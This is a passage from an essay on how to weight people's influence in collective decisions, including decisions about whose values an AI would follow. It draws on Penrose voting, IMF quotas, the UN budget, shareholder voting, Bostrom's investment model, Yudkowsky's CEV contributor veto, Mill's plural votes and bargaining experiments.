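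A person's vote changes the outcome only if it decides what their state's delegate does and the delegate's votes decide the outcome. Suppose everyone votes by tossing a coin. In a state with three voters, one voter is decisive if the other two split, which happens half the time. In a state with nine voters, the other eight have to split four against four, which happens 27% of the time. Tripling the number of voters cuts each person's chance by slightly less than half, rather than by two-thirds.

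For a large state with *N* voters, the chance is close to

√(2/(π*N*)).

A person's chance of deciding how their state votes is inversely proportional to the square root of the state's population. The chance is about 1 in 11,300 in a state of 81 million and about 1 in 7,500 in a state of 36 million. The person in the smaller state has 1.5 times the chance, since √81 is 9 and √36 is 6.

The larger state's delegate needs 1.5 times as much power to cancel that advantage, so the votes should be in the ratio 9:6. If votes were proportional to population, the ratio would be 9:4, and people in the larger state would have 1.5 times as much influence as people in the smaller one, even though votes per head were equal.

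This calculation assumes that a delegate's power is proportional to their votes, which is not always true. In the early years of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. The other countries all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never decide whether one of these proposals passed. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University later calculated that each EU country's power would be almost proportional to its votes if those votes were proportional to the square root of its population and the threshold were about 62% of all votes.

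The assumption that people vote like coin tosses is a more serious weakness. Voters in the same state read the same news and respond to the same events, so large electorates split almost evenly much less often than coin tosses would. Suppose that the share of a state voting yes is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. One person's chance of being decisive is then about 5/*N*, or 1 in 16.2 million in the larger state and 1 in 7.2 million in the smaller. These chances now differ by the same 9:4 ratio as the populations, so allocating votes in proportion to population equalises influence.

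Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the two patterns on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to population, not to its square root. Barberà and Jackson reached a compatible theoretical result in *On the Weights of Nations* (2006). They showed that a country's best weight is proportional to its population if every country consists of a few large blocs whose members think alike, and to the square root of its population if people make up their minds independently or in small groups.

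An AI that combined everyone's values directly would not need Penrose's correction, because there would be no delegates between the people and the result. The correction would matter if countries first worked out their own positions and an AI then combined those. Equal weight per person could then mean giving each country votes in proportion to its population or to the square root of its population, depending on how much people within a country agree.

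### Choosing before knowing one's group

In all these disputes, the parties knew which rule would favour them. Virginia called for population weighting and Delaware for equal states, and Poland argued for weighting by the square root of population when it was about to lose the votes it held under the Treaty of Nice. It is therefore hard to tell from their arguments what they would have considered fair if they had not known.

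In *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Weber (2014) used a laboratory experiment to try to separate fairness from self-interest. Participants belonged to groups of different sizes, each with one representative on a committee, and chose the committee's voting system. They made some of these choices behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which group they would be in.

Behind the veil, participants preferred systems in which each representative's power was proportional to the size of the group, and did not favour Penrose's rule. Weber measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the share of all possible orders of the representatives in which a given representative's votes bring the total up to the threshold. If three representatives have 2, 1 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 3, the first does this in four of the six orders, and so has two-thirds of the power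 with half of the votes. Making power proportional to population can therefore require allocating votes out of proportion to population.

Once participants knew which group they were in, they mostly preferred systems that promised them higher payoffs. Weber's result gives some support to equal weighting as an account of what people find fair when they have nothing to gain from another rule. It is weaker evidence that governments would accept equal weighting, since they already know how many people they have. The laboratory groups were also small and had no shared history to protect, and a Delawarean might care about Delaware in a way that a participant does not care about group B.

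### When a headcount won

Population weighting won outright in only one of these disputes, the one over districts within American states. The counties that lost voting weight could not leave, and the judges who reduced it did not depend on them for their positions. Where the smaller parties had to consent, they kept at least part of their advantage. Delaware could stay out of the union, and Poland could veto a treaty. India's southern states could not leave, but the government needed their parties' votes to reach two-thirds, which gave them the same kind of leverage as a threat to leave.

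The size of the concession depended on how much the other parties needed the holdout. The large states in 1787 believed that a union without the small ones might fail, so they permanently accepted equal votes for states in one house of the legislature. In 2007, the other EU governments could imagine going ahead without Poland, and they only let it keep its old votes for a few more years. If an AI project needed every government's cooperation, its situation would be closer to that of 1787, and small countries could demand equal votes for states. If a few large countries could build the AI alone, small countries would have less bargaining power and might not get even an equal share for each of their citizens.

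Provisional rules also proved durable. Congress gave each colony one vote because it lacked figures "at present", and the Senate still follows that rule. India's freeze was meant to last 25 years and will have lasted 75 if the new amendment takes effect and runs its course. In both cases, the people who benefited from the temporary weights had a say in whether to replace them, and by the time a better count was available, they had more to lose from it. The same could happen if developers gave countries or users rough weights until they could measure people's values properly, unless those weights expired automatically.

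## Weighting by stake

Small states have usually defended their extra weight by citing their independence. Rich countries and large investors usually argue for votes in proportion to what they contribute or own. People defend this weighting by stake for several reasons, which don't always favour the same party.

### Paying, losing and leaving

Many people think that those who pay for something should decide how to run it. Suppose ten neighbours build a shared road for £10,000. One owns a haulage firm and pays £9,100, and the other nine pay £100 each. With equal votes, the nine could add an ornamental fountain, mostly at the haulier's expense. The usual objection to weighting votes by payment is that payments reflect wealth as well as commitment. If the haulier earns £1 million a year, £9,100 is 0.9% of their income. A neighbour who earns £10,000 and pays £100 gives up a slightly larger share,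 1%, but would get only 1% of the votes, while the haulier would get 91%.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. If the road would run through one neighbour's kitchen, that neighbour should have the largest say, even if they pay nothing. However, people have an incentive to exaggerate what they could lose, and they disagree about how to compare a kitchen with a firm's profits. If an AI could decide how everyone lives, or whether they live at all, then everyone has nearly everything at stake. Weighting by stake would then support equal weights, much as John Sullivan's argument did for the colonies in 1774.

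The haulier might also threaten to leave. If they can build a private road for £8,000, the others may have to offer them extra votes to keep their £9,100. This is the walk-away condition, but without a threat of fighting. It explains why people make such concessions but doesn't show that they are fair, and it rewards anyone who makes their threat more credible. A government that expects its weight in a shared AI to depend on how well it could do alone has a reason to start its own AI project, which would contribute to the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

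### Quotas at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota meant to reflect its position in the world economy. As the IMF (2026) explains in its *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, quotas determine how much members must pay in and most of their voting power. Quotas also guide how much members can borrow, and they set each member's share when the IMF issues special drawing rights (SDRs), its own reserve asset.

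An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) lists Ethiopia's quota as 300.7 million SDRs and its total as 4,459 votes. The quota accounts for 3,007 of these, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. Ethiopia therefore has 0.09% of the votes, compared with 0.06% of the quotas. The United States has about 16% of the votes, which gives each American roughly 70 times the voting power of each Ethiopian.

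The founders gave each member a fixed 250 basic votes as a concession to the equality of states. These originally made up 11.3% of all votes, but governments kept raising the quotas. If a fund has 10 basic votes and 90 quota votes, and the quota votes grow fivefold, the basic votes fall from 10% of the total to 2.2%. New members brought basic votes of their own, but quotas grew so much faster that by the early 2000s the basic votes' share had fallen to 2.1%, without anyone having to propose abolishing them.

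In 2008, the IMF's governors agreed to triple the basic votes and to fix their share of the total, so that later quota increases could not shrink it again. The IMF (2008) reported that 175 countries with 93% of the voting power were in favour and three were against. The change took effect in March 2011, after 117 members with 85% of the votes ratified it. Basic votes now make up 5.5% of the total, about half their original share. People who want an AI to guarantee everyone some minimum influence would also have to choose between a fixed amount, whose share shrinks as other weights grow, and a fixed fraction of the total.

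The other 94.5% of the votes depend on how governments measure stake. A formula agreed in 2008 gives 50% of the weight to the size of a country's economy, 30% to its openness to trade and finance, 15% to how much its foreign income varies, and 5% to its reserves. It then raises the total to the power of 0.95, so a country that scores 100 times as high as another gets only 79 times the calculated quota. Governments use the calculated quotas as a guide and negotiate the actual ones.

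The actual quotas lag well behind changes in the world economy. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), China has 6.40% of the quotas and Japan has 6.47%, although China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's. Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* calculates that emerging and developing economies, including China, produce 60% of the world's output but hold 40% of IMF votes.

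Some contributions to the IMF also bring no votes, such as Japan's 18% share of the New Arrangements to Borrow, a pool of credit that the IMF can draw on if its quota money runs short. The countries with the most to lose from the IMF's decisions are often its poorer borrowers, which have very few votes and may have to cut spending or raise taxes as a condition of a loan. The IMF therefore weights votes mostly by economic size, and only partly by what countries pay or stand to lose.

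The United States can veto the most important decisions with 16% of the votes, because those decisions need 85%. In the 1970s, when the American share was falling toward 20%, governments raised the threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the veto. Any change to the quotas needs this majority, so the United States can block a reduction in its own weight.

The IMF's governors agreed to the latest reform in December 2023. It would raise every quota by 50%, leaving members' shares unchanged. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented, so the United States, which has more than 15%, can block it. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, but the United States had not. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that some Republicans in Congress thought the deal favoured China because it included an agreement to revise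 the shares later. In May, the IMF's board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November. In mid-October, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

Governments have made even less progress on the shares themselves. They last agreed to shift votes towards large emerging economies in 2010, and the US Congress took until December 2015 to approve the change. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), they had promised to develop options for another shift by June 2025, but postponed the work to 2026 and settled for principles. Under the principles, completed in April 2026, shares should better reflect the world economy, but change should be gradual and the poorest members' shares should be protected. The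 members have agreed to work on a new formula. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported in October that one option could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. The current review is due to end in 2028.

Votes weighted by stake have mostly replaced equal votes at the IMF, where the remaining equal votes are called basic votes. But the weights came to reflect the stakes of an earlier period, and the countries that benefited from the outdated weights could delay an update.

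### The United Nations budget

Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but its dues depend mainly on its ability to pay. In the mid-1980s, the United States paid 25% of the regular budget. About half of the 159 members paid the minimum of 0.01% each, or less than 1% altogether. A budget needed a two-thirds majority, so countries that together paid only a few per cent of it could pass one against the opposition of all the large contributors.

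In August 1985, Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum that limited American payments to 20% of the UN budget unless members got votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. Japan paid almost 11% of the budget, so under such a rule it and the United States would together have had more than a third of the votes, enough to block any budget.

The UN could not grant the American demand without amending its charter, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the members. The demand had no chance of getting that approval, because most members would have been voting to give up nearly all their influence over the budget. But the United States could stop paying without anyone's permission, and its arrears grew to several hundred million dollars.

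In December 1986, the General Assembly agreed on a compromise that kept one vote per state. A smaller committee that included the United States would consider an early outline of each budget and decide by consensus, so large contributors could hold up a budget before it reached the full Assembly. In late 1987, Congress dropped its demand for weighted votes and tied full payment to the new procedure. President Ronald Reagan began releasing the withheld money in 1988.

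The UN thus refused to weight votes by stake but gave its largest contributor something close to a veto. This near-veto depends on custom, and the Assembly can still outvote any member. In December 2007, it passed a budget by 142 votes to 1, with the United States against. A country that stops paying also risks losing its vote in the Assembly, which happens if it falls two years behind.

The United States had leverage because the UN needs new money every year. Investors in an AI project would have similar leverage while the project needed their money to buy chips and electricity, but they might lose that leverage once the AI could pay for itself. They therefore have reason to ask for permanent rights early, and people who want equal weights have reason to offer them something else, such as a share of the profits.

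### The court that governments could not fill

At the UN, equal votes were already in force, and contributors had to persuade others to give up that equality. In 1907, by contrast, governments were designing a new institution, and a disagreement about weights could prevent its creation.

Delegates from 44 countries met in 1907 at the Second Hague Peace Conference, where the United States, Germany and Britain proposed a permanent international court with 17 judges. Eight great powers would each have a judge throughout the court's first 12 years. The other countries would take turns in the remaining nine seats, for periods that depended on their importance. Supporters argued that countries with more people and trade had a greater interest in the court's decisions.

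Ruy Barbosa, the Brazilian delegate, led the opposition. He argued that sovereign states were equal before the law and that a court, of all institutions, could not begin by ranking them. He also resented the low rank that the plan gave Brazil. Barbosa wanted every country to appoint a judge, with the judges sitting in turn. The great powers rejected this because they did not want a court on which they might have no judge of their own. The conference approved a draft treaty that left out how to choose the judges, and recommended that governments adopt it once they had agreed on a method, but they never did.

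The same conference did accept unequal seats for another court, which was to hear disputes over merchant ships captured in wartime. The eight great powers would always have had 8 of its 15 judges. Ten countries signed the treaty but rejected the allocation of seats. The others probably found it easier to accept because countries differed so visibly in how many ships they had to lose. This court never opened either, mainly because Britain did not ratify the rules of naval warfare that the court was supposed to apply.

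After the First World War, the League of Nations offered a way around the problem. It had an Assembly, in which all members were equal, and a smaller Council, in which the great powers had permanent seats. In 1920, the American lawyer Elihu Root and the British judge Lord Phillimore proposed that candidates for a new court should need a majority in both bodies. Root compared this to the two houses of the American Congress. Governments accepted the plan, and the Permanent Court of International Justice opened in 1922. Barbosa was among the first judges elected, though he died before taking his seat.

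No country was guaranteed a judge, and neither the great powers nor the small ones could fill the court alone. Each side had to find candidates the other would accept, which is easier than agreeing on a permanent ranking of countries.

Today's International Court of Justice uses the same method, with the UN's General Assembly and Security Council as the two bodies. For decades, the Council's permanent members could usually count on having a judge, but this custom protected them less than a treaty guarantee would have. In 2017, a majority of the Assembly supported Dalveer Bhandari of India over Christopher Greenwood of Britain, whom the Council preferred. Britain withdrew Greenwood after several rounds of voting, leaving the court without a British judge for the first time.

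### From capped votes to one share, one vote

Owning more of a company usually brings more votes today, but many early companies limited how many votes a large shareholder could have. Alexander Hamilton considered the question in 1790 when he designed a national bank for the United States. He thought that one vote per share would make it too easy for a few large shareholders to take control, while one vote per shareholder would give the large ones less weight than was reasonable. He recommended a "prudent mean", which Congress wrote into the bank's charter in 1791:

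| Shares owned | Votes | Shares per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 30 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 33.3 |

Shareholders could evade such scales by lending shares to their friends. Someone with 200 shares in the bank had 30 votes, but 100 friends with 2 shares each would have had 100 votes. In the 1760s, rival factions in Britain's East India Company created many votes this way. Parliament responded in 1767 by making people hold their shares for six months before they could vote. Any rule that gives small holders more votes per share needs a reliable way to tell whether two holders are really separate people.

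During the nineteenth century, most American companies moved to one vote per share. Britain moved more slowly, and its model rules for companies kept a sliding scale until the early twentieth century.

Historians disagree about why this happened. Colleen Dunlavy, in *From Citizens to Plutocrats* (2004), emphasises a change in how people thought about companies. Early shareholders resembled citizens of a small republic, and limits on their votes reflected a belief that members should have some equality. Later, people came to think of a company as a pool of capital, in which votes should be proportional to the money each shareholder invested.

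Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, in *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* (2014), give an economic explanation. Many early shareholders were also customers. Local merchants and farmers bought shares in a bank, canal or toll road because they needed its services, and they feared that one large owner would raise prices or refuse to serve competitors. Capped votes protected them. When companies faced more competition, or governments regulated their prices, shareholders needed less protection and cared mainly about profits.

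The economic explanation accounts better for why limits on votes were common in banks and transport companies but much rarer in manufacturing. It also fits the survival of one member, one vote in many cooperatives, whose members are usually their customers or suppliers. But Dunlavy's account helps explain why people at the time so often argued about shareholders' votes in the language of democracy and aristocracy. Other historians stress the need to attract capital, since a wealthy investor had less reason to buy a thousand shares if the last eight hundred brought no votes.

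Much of the change also came through new companies, whose founders could write one vote per share into their charters without asking shareholders of older companies to give anything up. At the UN and in The Hague, the countries that stood to lose weight had to consent. AI developers are more like the companies, because each can choose new weights for its own system. If one developer gave everyone equal weight, a competitor that offered its investors more influence might attract more money, and equal weighting could become rare without anyone voting to abandon it.

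### Bostrom's open investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. People and governments everywhere would be able to buy shares in these companies. A national government would still set safety rules and could stop dangerous work, but it would promise not to take the companies over. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", although reality only approximates it.

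In one version, a single American company sells several kinds of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10, and class C shares 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares, but the company would reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founding parties could receive class C shares. A limit of perhaps 20% per country would stop any one country from buying too much of the company.

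Bostrom's main argument is that ownership changes incentives. A rich or powerful person who owns part of the company has a reason to defend its property rights instead of trying to seize the company. A rival government that can buy a share of the profits and some votes has less reason to race or to sabotage the project. It might still build its own AI for security reasons, as Bostrom acknowledges, but perhaps less urgently. This is an argument for giving those who could leave a reason to stay, though the arrangement also lets people who could never have built an AI buy influence.

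He also argues that the model is fairer than a project owned by the American government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

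This comparison covers ownership, but the different classes of share can make control far more unequal. Suppose 1% of the shares are class C, with 1,000 votes each, and the rest are class A, with one vote each. The owners of that 1% then control 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. The limit of 20% per country would not prevent this if it applied only to the number of shares.

Equal weighting of persons would have a Gini coefficient of 0, so both of Bostrom's alternatives are very far from it. He concedes that each person in poorer countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them and let them vote on how to use the shares. He responds to the remaining inequality by asking what the realistic alternative is. He thinks a more inclusive project, for example under the UN, might not attract the support of people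 who now have power and money, and might take too long to set up.

He also considers the argument that an enormous prize would make everyone's share large enough. He doubts that this would reassure people beforehand, even if it is true. A government might trust shares it already owns more than a prediction that someone will share a galaxy generously. The same doubt applies to equal weighting, because powerful people would have to give up influence now for a share of something that does not yet exist.

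Under Bostrom's proposal, investors would still depend on the host government to keep its promises. He proposes treaties, legal protection and data centres in several countries, so that those countries could seize the equipment if the host government broke its promises. The UN's experience suggests that contributors do well when they can withhold something, but minority shareholders in an AI company might have nothing to withhold once they had paid for their shares.

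Governments could also be the investors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat, a satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964, with votes based on investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, it accepted a 40% limit for any member, and shares then followed each country's use of the satellites. So the dominant contributor agreed to a smaller share, though it was giving up influence over telephone and television links, which mattered far less than an AGI would.

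Bostrom's model weights votes inside the company by stake instead of counting them equally. He intends it for the period before superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink government altogether. Shareholders would be in a strong position to influence whose values a later AI followed, though they would not necessarily decide this themselves.

### The contributors' check on CEV

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives contributors a much narrower role. Everyone alive has equal weight in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and the people who built or paid for the AI can only approve or reject the result.

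He designed this check for the case of a selfish majority. In his example, 90% of humanity would happily create and enslave artificial people, and would enjoy it so much that they would outweigh the other 10% even in a system that counted strength of feeling. The project's contributors are in the minority. Yudkowsky thinks fairness does not require them to hand over control, because the result would be terribly unfair to the artificial people. The majority also did nothing to support the project, so the contributors would not be betraying their backers.

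The AI would follow this procedure:

1. It works out the CEV of everyone alive, with equal weights.
2. It works out the CEV of the contributors, weighted by contribution, and uses this only to approve or reject the first result.
3. If the contributors' CEV rejects the result, the AI starts again with everyone alive. This time, it leaves out those parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would act alone and without concern for others if they had the power to.
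4. The contributors' CEV approves or rejects this fallback. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely, and people decide what to do next.

Yudkowsky suggests measuring contributions by some mixture of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. These measures can give very different weights. An investor who gives £10 million out of £1 billion contributes 100,000 times as much as someone who gives £100 out of £200, but the investor gives only 1% of their money and the other person gives half.

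Anyone with a veto can normally use it to demand concessions, which was Madison's complaint about equal votes for states. Yudkowsky tries to prevent this by removing strategic considerations from the calculation. Suppose the contributors would value everyone's CEV at 70 points and the fallback at 80, and consider anything below 20 intolerable. If they acted strategically, they would reject the 70 to get the 80. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, they reject the first result only if it is intolerable, so they approve the 70. The AI also ignores any wish to change the first result so that it passes the check. Otherwise, the contributors could influence that result just by having a veto.

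An AI could apply these restrictions to people's extrapolated wishes, but nobody can apply them to the actual contributors during the project. An investor who dislikes the procedure can demand a larger role before paying, just as Congress withheld money from the UN until it got better terms.

Yudkowsky justifies the fallback by saying that people who think it acceptable to use power without regard for others cannot consistently object when the contributors use their power to exclude that part of them. He similarly justifies the final shutdown by saying that fairness does not oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

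This defence is most convincing if the contributors are better than everyone else, as they are in the example. If the contributors are the selfish ones, they could reject both a decent result and the fallback, then build a different AI that serves only themselves. The procedure removes selfishness from the fallback but does not remove it from the contributors' vote. The danger would be smaller if a second group, such as a random sample of humanity, had to approve any restart of the project, but investors would then have less reason to contribute.

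Stake gives contributors a veto here, but no extra influence over what everyone's CEV contains. The fallback departs further from equal weighting, because it gives some people less weight based on how they would treat others if they had power. A billionaire and a farm labourer would face the same test of character, regardless of what they paid.

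## Weighting by merit

Yudkowsky's fallback reduces people's influence only where they would abuse power. Weighting by merit goes much further by giving more votes to people with better judgment or better values. Its best-known defender also wanted nearly everyone to have a vote.

### Mill's extra votes

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), called near-universal suffrage "absolutely necessary" to good government, and he wanted women to vote on the same terms as men. But most voters would then be manual labourers, and he feared that they would know too little about politics and would pass laws to benefit their own class. He wanted outnumbered groups to have a hearing in parliament and a chance to persuade the majority, and he wanted educated people to have extra votes.

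His argument has three premises: some people judge better than others, a fair test can identify them, and everyone else could accept the ranking. To support the first, he imagined two people who share a business and disagree about how to run it. He saw no injustice in giving more weight to the opinion of whichever partner was wiser or knew much more.

Mill rejected wealth as the test because people often get rich by luck. He would have preferred a national examination. Until a reliable one existed, he was willing to use occupation as a rough guide, as long as anyone, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor.

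Mill thought people could accept having a smaller say than someone wiser, but that having no say at all was insulting. He wrote that only a fool would be offended by the idea that another person's opinion, or even their wish, deserved more consideration. He also held that the people with extra votes, or the class most of them came from, must never be able to outvote everyone else.

That limit is hard to keep. Suppose that, under the 1859 scale, a town has 700 unskilled labourers with one vote each, 200 skilled labourers with two, 60 foremen with three and 40 professionals with six. The 300 people with extra votes hold 820 of the 1,520 votes, or 54%, so they can outvote the other 700.

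Mill later admitted in his *Autobiography* that, as far as he could tell, the proposal had "found favour with nobody". Those who wanted unequal votes wanted to give the extra votes to people with property rather than people with knowledge.

### Brennan's epistocracy

The philosopher Jason Brennan revived the case in *Against Democracy* (2016) under the name epistocracy, meaning rule by the knowledgeable. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict someone without listening to the evidence, they wrong the defendant. Governments also enforce voters' decisions on people who never agreed to them, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to competent decisions. On this view, extra votes are meant to protect everyone else, not to reward the people who get them.

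Brennan considers several systems, including extra votes for people who pass a test and a veto for a council of well-informed citizens. Under another of his proposals, which needs no extra votes, everyone votes, answers factual questions about politics, and reports details such as age, sex and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had known the facts. Suppose 30% of poor pensioners with low scores support a tax, compared with 60% of those with high scores. The method would treat 60% of all poor pensioners as supporters. This resembles a crude version of CEV. But pensioners who follow politics closely may also have different values from those who don't, and the method would wrongly attribute that difference to knowledge.

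Voting theory supports extra votes for better judges under some conditions. Suppose a group wants the right answer to a yes-or-no question, each member has a known probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the group does best if each member's weight is proportional to

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Someone who is right 90% of the time should then have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, and someone who does no better than a coin toss should have no weight.

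The gain is small in large groups, because a simple majority of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time is already right about 98% of the time. The formula can also do harm if mistakes are not independent. If ten experts learned the same false theory from the same teacher, giving each of them extra weight amplifies that one error. The formula also applies only where there is a right answer, which is what people dispute when they disagree about values.

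### Who could accept the ranking

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to more power: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people could reasonably reject any proposed ranking of who judges better. For example, a devout farmer and a secular economist can agree that some people are wiser than others but disagree about whether that wisdom comes from scripture or statistics.

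Equal voting also lets some people overrule others, but Estlund thinks it needs less justification than weighting by merit because it doesn't require anyone to accept that a neighbour is their superior.

His other objection applies even if everyone agrees that a test measures knowledge. People from some races and classes get more education than others, so they would win more of the extra votes. These voters may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Testers could adjust the results for race and income, but they can't adjust for a bias that nobody has noticed.

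Brennan replies that badly informed votes may do little for disadvantaged people, who need to know which policies would help them. Democracies also exclude children, largely because of doubts about their judgement. Estlund only has to show that people can reasonably suspect educated voters of bias, not that the bias exists. That standard may be too easy to meet, since under equal voting a minority could just as reasonably suspect the majority of sharing a hidden bias.

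A more practical problem with tests is that somebody has to write and mark them. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, often by asking them harder questions than they asked white applicants. Congress suspended such tests across much of the South in 1965.

### Plural votes in Belgium

Belgium tried something like Mill's system. Until 1893, only men who paid enough tax could vote for its parliament, which left about 137,000 voters in a country of six million. When parliament rejected universal male suffrage that April, the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Within a week, parliament agreed to a compromise that gave every man aged 25 or over at least one vote, and some men two or three.

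A man could get one extra vote if he was at least 35, had a family and paid a small tax on his home. He could get another for owning property or savings above a certain value. A man with a higher-education diploma got two extra votes, but nobody could have more than three votes in all. Women could not vote, whatever their education. The table gives approximate figures for the election of 1894.

| Votes per man | Men | Share of voters | Share of votes |
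|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850,000 | 62% | 40% |
| 2 | 290,000 | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 220,000 | 16% | 32% |

The men with extra votes could therefore outvote everyone else, which Mill had said must never happen. Most of them qualified through family or property rather than education.

The system mainly helped the Catholic Party, which was strong among farmers and small property owners. The party won 104 of the 152 seats in 1894 and kept its majority until the First World War. In 1912 it received only about 51% of the votes, so it may have owed its majority to the extra votes.

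Workers went on strike for equal votes again in 1902 and 1913. The 1913 strike involved around 400,000 people but won only a promise to study the question. To change the system lawfully, reformers needed two-thirds of a parliament elected under it.

The war ended the deadlock. In November 1918, with Germany defeated and the government afraid of unrest, King Albert and leaders of the main parties agreed to hold the next election with one vote for every man over 21. They held it in 1919, before amending the constitution. The Catholics lost their majority and won only slightly more seats than the socialists. The new parliament then changed the constitution to match the new voting rule.

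### University and business votes in Britain

In Britain, graduates of some universities could vote for a university member of parliament as well as a local one. Oxford and Cambridge had their own seats from 1603, and other universities gained them later. Men who owned property or business premises in several constituencies could also vote in each. Elections took place over several weeks, which gave them time to travel. Around 1910, roughly half a million of Britain's eight million voters had more than one vote.

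Most plural voters voted Conservative, and Liberals believed they lost dozens of seats because of plural voting. In 1906 the House of Lords, which had a large Conservative majority, blocked a Liberal bill to abolish the practice, and it rejected others just before the First World War. A 1918 law limited everyone to two votes, one at home and one for a business or university.

The university seats offer some evidence for Mill's view that educated voters would choose well. Between the wars their voters elected several independents, including Eleanor Rathbone, who campaigned for family allowances, and A. P. Herbert, who got Parliament to reform the divorce law. But they most often elected Conservatives, and each seat had far fewer voters than an ordinary one.

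Labour abolished both kinds of extra vote in 1948, after winning a large majority. The Conservatives promised to restore the university seats, but didn't when they returned to power in 1951. By then graduates had no seats they could use to defend their extra vote, and a government that restored it would have had to explain to everyone else why they deserved only one.

Extra votes lasted much longer in Britain than in Belgium, perhaps because they mattered less. In Britain they rarely decided who governed, while in Belgium most voters could see that a minority outvoted them at every election.

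### Earned claims in the laboratory

Most of the extra votes in both countries came from owning property, so we can learn little from their history about how people respond to those who have visibly earned a larger share. Economists have tested this with money. Two strangers usually divide a sum equally when neither has earned any of it.

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, had 45 pairs of students in Vienna play the heads of two departments in a firm. Both students in each pair took a general-knowledge quiz. By the firm's past practice, the one with more correct answers would get 1,660 points and the other 830. The students then rolled dice that, 11 times out of 12, cut the budget to 2,050 points, worth about €15. If they didn't agree on how to divide it within 15 minutes, both got nothing.

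Only 11% of the agreements were equal splits. The better performers got 60.5% on average, and the most common agreement gave them two-thirds, the same proportion as in the past. Before the talks, the students had privately stated what share a neutral arbitrator would consider fair for the better performers. The better performers said 64%, and the worse performers said 61.6%. This supports Mill's expectation that people can accept a ranking that puts them second.

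The students could cite the past division as well as the quiz. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015) removed the past division in *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*. Their 174 pairs of students in Maastricht took a quiz and bargained over a sum that grew with their combined score. Some pairs learned who had done better, but not by how much. For some, there was also a 75% chance that luck alone had set the size of the sum.

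| What the pair knew | What set the sum | Equal agreements | Better performer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who did better | Quiz | 67.7% | 51.1% |
| Nothing about who did better | Probably luck | 74.4% | 50.2% |
| Who did better | Quiz | 8.6% | 55.0% |
| Who did better | Probably luck | 13.9% | 54.8% |

Knowing who had done better on the quiz was enough to make most pairs divide the sum unequally, even when the quiz had probably not affected its size. But the better performers gained only about five percentage points. The pairs also took longer to agree, averaging between six and a half and just over eight minutes, compared with four and a half when nobody knew who had done better. The better performers defended the claim they had earned, and their partners didn't fully accept it.

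In the experiment by Bolton and Karagözoğlu, better performers received 55% on average when both players bargained freely, 60% when the better performer could also end the talks with a final offer, and 64% when that offer was the only step. The students treated merit as a reason for a larger share, but this added power hardly changed what they thought fair. In all three versions, better performers put the better performer's fair share at 65–67%, and worse performers put it at 56–59%.

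People also disagree about what counts as merit. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, gave 96 Norwegian business students money to invest. Chance decided whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Each student was then paired with another and proposed how to divide what the two had produced.

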